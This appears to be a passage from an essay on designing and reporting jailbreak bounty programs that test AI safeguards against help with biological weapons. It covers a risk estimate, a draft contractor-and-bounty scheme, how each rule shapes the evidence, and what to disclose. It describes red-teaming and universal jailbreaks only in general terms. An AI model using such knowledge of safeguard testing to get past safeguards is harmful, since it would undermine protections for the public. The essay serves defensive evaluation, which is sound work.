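The next step is to work out whether the extra hours would stop anyone. Clymer and colleagues estimate annual risk as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

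Safeguards change p(t) by using up some of the attacker's time. If a novice with the unguarded model makes Q requests a day, r requests take r ÷ Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r ÷ Q + E(r) days, where E(r) comes from the evasion curve. The developer calculates the risk with the guarded model and subtracts the risk if nobody had the model at all. (The printed formula for the second case uses the unguarded model's success rates, which appears to be a slip.)

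The table shows an example with invented numbers, in which getting past the safeguards takes two months and every request after that takes no extra time.

| Time a person will spend | People per year | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 4 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
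| Expected successes per year | | 0.014 | 0.205 | 0.110 |

The safeguards cut the added risk roughly in half, from 0.191 expected successes a year to 0.096. They stop the five least patient people but hardly affect the one who will spend a year. Most of the remaining risk comes from that person, and no bounty can measure how many such people there are.

E(r) is also hard to measure over such long periods with a bounty. Participants in Anthropic's 2024 program averaged about 26 hours each, so most of their curves would stop long before two months of full-time work. Clymer and colleagues have the developer extrapolate from the curves, but they admit this is difficult and prefer that testing continue for as long as the model is available.

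If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the paper's hypothetical developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, risk took three months to cross the threshold with the paper's example numbers. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the argument works only for harms that take a long time to prepare. The paper leaves faster harms as an open problem.

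The paper describes the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The calculation assumes that the AI model affects risk only by saving people time, and that novices won't change their requests because of the safeguards. Even so, a developer that uses the calculation has to state how many attackers it expects and how persistent they will be, and critics can then challenge those numbers.

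### A draft program

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends a similar process without the mathematics. Developers should state what their safeguards must prevent and which actors they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and justify their conclusion. The AISI post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that developers need thresholds for their measurements, so that they can use a result to decide whether to release a model.

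AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses the effort experts need to jailbreak a model as a measure, and describes a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a developer whose program finds none should first suspect that the program was too small.

The draft below applies these ideas to a bounty. The numbers are illustrative.

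| Rule | Draft |
|---|---|
| Threat | A novice with under $30,000, working alone for up to three months, who wants help with a biological weapon |
| Claim to test | Few people could get most of that help within 150 hours |
| Safeguard | The version planned for release, unchanged for 12 weeks; bans recorded but not enforced |
| Questions | Twelve, four from each of three stages of the work, kept from the team that builds the safeguard |
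| Bar | Nine of twelve answered, with any prompts; each answer reaches 75 percent of the unguarded score and a biologist confirms that it would help |
| Attackers | Twenty skilled contractors who each work 150 hours, plus bounty participants admitted by application |
| Pay | $100 an hour for contractors; for everyone, $1,000 per answered question or $40,000 for a full break, paid for each distinct method |
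| Access | Free queries, practice questions, scripts, other AI models and any published jailbreak |
| Comparison | Five more contractors attack a version with refusal training alone, under the same rules |
| Report | Published within 90 days of closing, whatever the result |

The contractors' wages guarantee that some people will keep trying for 150 hours, which is longer than any discovery time reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. If 14 percent of equally skilled people could break the safeguard in that time, the chance that all twenty contractors would fail is only 5 percent (0.86^20). If all twenty did fail, that would be good evidence that fewer than about one in seven such people could break it in 150 hours. The share of novices who could do so should be even lower, if the contractors are more skilled than novices.

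A limit of one in seven is not very reassuring. Lowering it to one in twenty would take 59 contractors and $885,000 in wages, compared with $300,000 for 20 contractors. The limit also applies only to 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, so the developer would still have to judge how many attackers would continue for longer.

The comparison group tests the program itself. If its five contractors can't break a model protected only by refusal training, the questions may be too hard or the grading too strict, and the main group's failure would be weak evidence that the classifiers work.

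### How one rule changes the claim

Each row of the next table changes one rule in the draft and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | What a null result would support |
|---|---|
| 150 contractors work 20 hours each | Fewer than 2 percent of such people could break the safeguard in 20 hours |
| No contractors, only bounty participants | Nobody reported a break before giving up |
| One fixed prompt must answer all twelve questions | Nobody found such a prompt, though a method adapted to each question may exist |
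| Half the unguarded score is enough, with no biologist's check | Nobody got even half-detailed answers to nine questions |
| No scripts | Nobody broke it by hand |
| The developer repairs weaknesses every week | The safeguard and the repairs together held out |
| The safeguard team sees the questions | The safeguard protects these twelve questions |

The first change keeps the total at 3,000 hours, so a headline giving only the total would stay the same. But the result would no longer be evidence about an attack that takes 100 hours to develop.

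If the rules set a lower standard for what counts as a successful answer, finding no break is stronger evidence that the safeguards work, but a reported break is less worrying. The developer should therefore record every score and report the result at both the lower and the higher standard.

Banning scripts has become harder to defend. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test limited to hand-written attacks would leave out attackers who have such a tool.

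### What to publish and what to keep secret

A developer should announce its program before it starts, because otherwise it can choose which results to mention. Suppose a safeguard has a 50 percent chance of surviving each of four programs. The developer then has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one null result to publish. Outsiders can interpret that result only if they know about the other three programs.

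Secrecy is justified for some details and not for others.

| Subject | Fix beforehand | Publish afterwards | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Number, subject and stages | Success rates, with the questions unlabeled | Wording and rubrics |
| Grading | Pass threshold and who decides disputes | Error rates from a checked sample | Hazardous answers |
| Participants | Entry terms, pay and who counts as active | Hours and best result for each person | Names |
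| Safeguard | Version and rules for changing it | Changes made and share of ordinary traffic refused | Details that help people evade it |
| Breaks | Rules for counting and excluding reports | Every candidate, including rejected ones, with reasons | Working prompts |
| Decision | Result that would delay release | What the developer did | Nothing |

The case for secrecy is clearest when the questions are hazardous. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could substitute less dangerous questions if it can show that the safeguard treats them the same way. The developer would still have to keep the substitutes from the team that builds the safeguard. To let an outside reviewer confirm that the questions and rubrics haven't changed, without making them public, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that anyone with the original can check. Adding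 a random string to the file first would stop people from testing guesses against the code.

Disclosing live weaknesses in AI systems calls for more caution than disclosing ordinary software bugs. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that weaknesses in machine-learning systems are often hard to identify precisely but can be easy to exploit. That is a good reason to withhold the prompts that worked, even after a fix. It doesn't justify withholding the number of breaks, the hours they took or the reasons for rejecting a report, since these details would help an attacker little.

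AISI recommends that developers let third parties review the full justification and consider publishing a redacted version. This is a reasonable compromise if the reviewers can see rejected reports and say publicly whether they agree with the developer's count. If the developer chooses the reviewers and controls what they can say, outsiders still have to trust the developer.

The report should also include breaks found outside the program, so outsiders need a way to tell the developer about them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. That sample was much broader than the few companies that run jailbreak bounties, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper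 and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers also lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to the leading developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which has red-teamed Anthropic's classifiers, so he knows the problem well and has a professional interest in it.

British officials have begun to set standards for bounties and disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre thought the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties could be useful. The two bodies also proposed best practices for such programs. Professional Security says these practices drew partly on AISI's experience judging a Gray Swan contest. A developer could follow the practices and still report its results selectively, unless it also committed in advance to publishing them.
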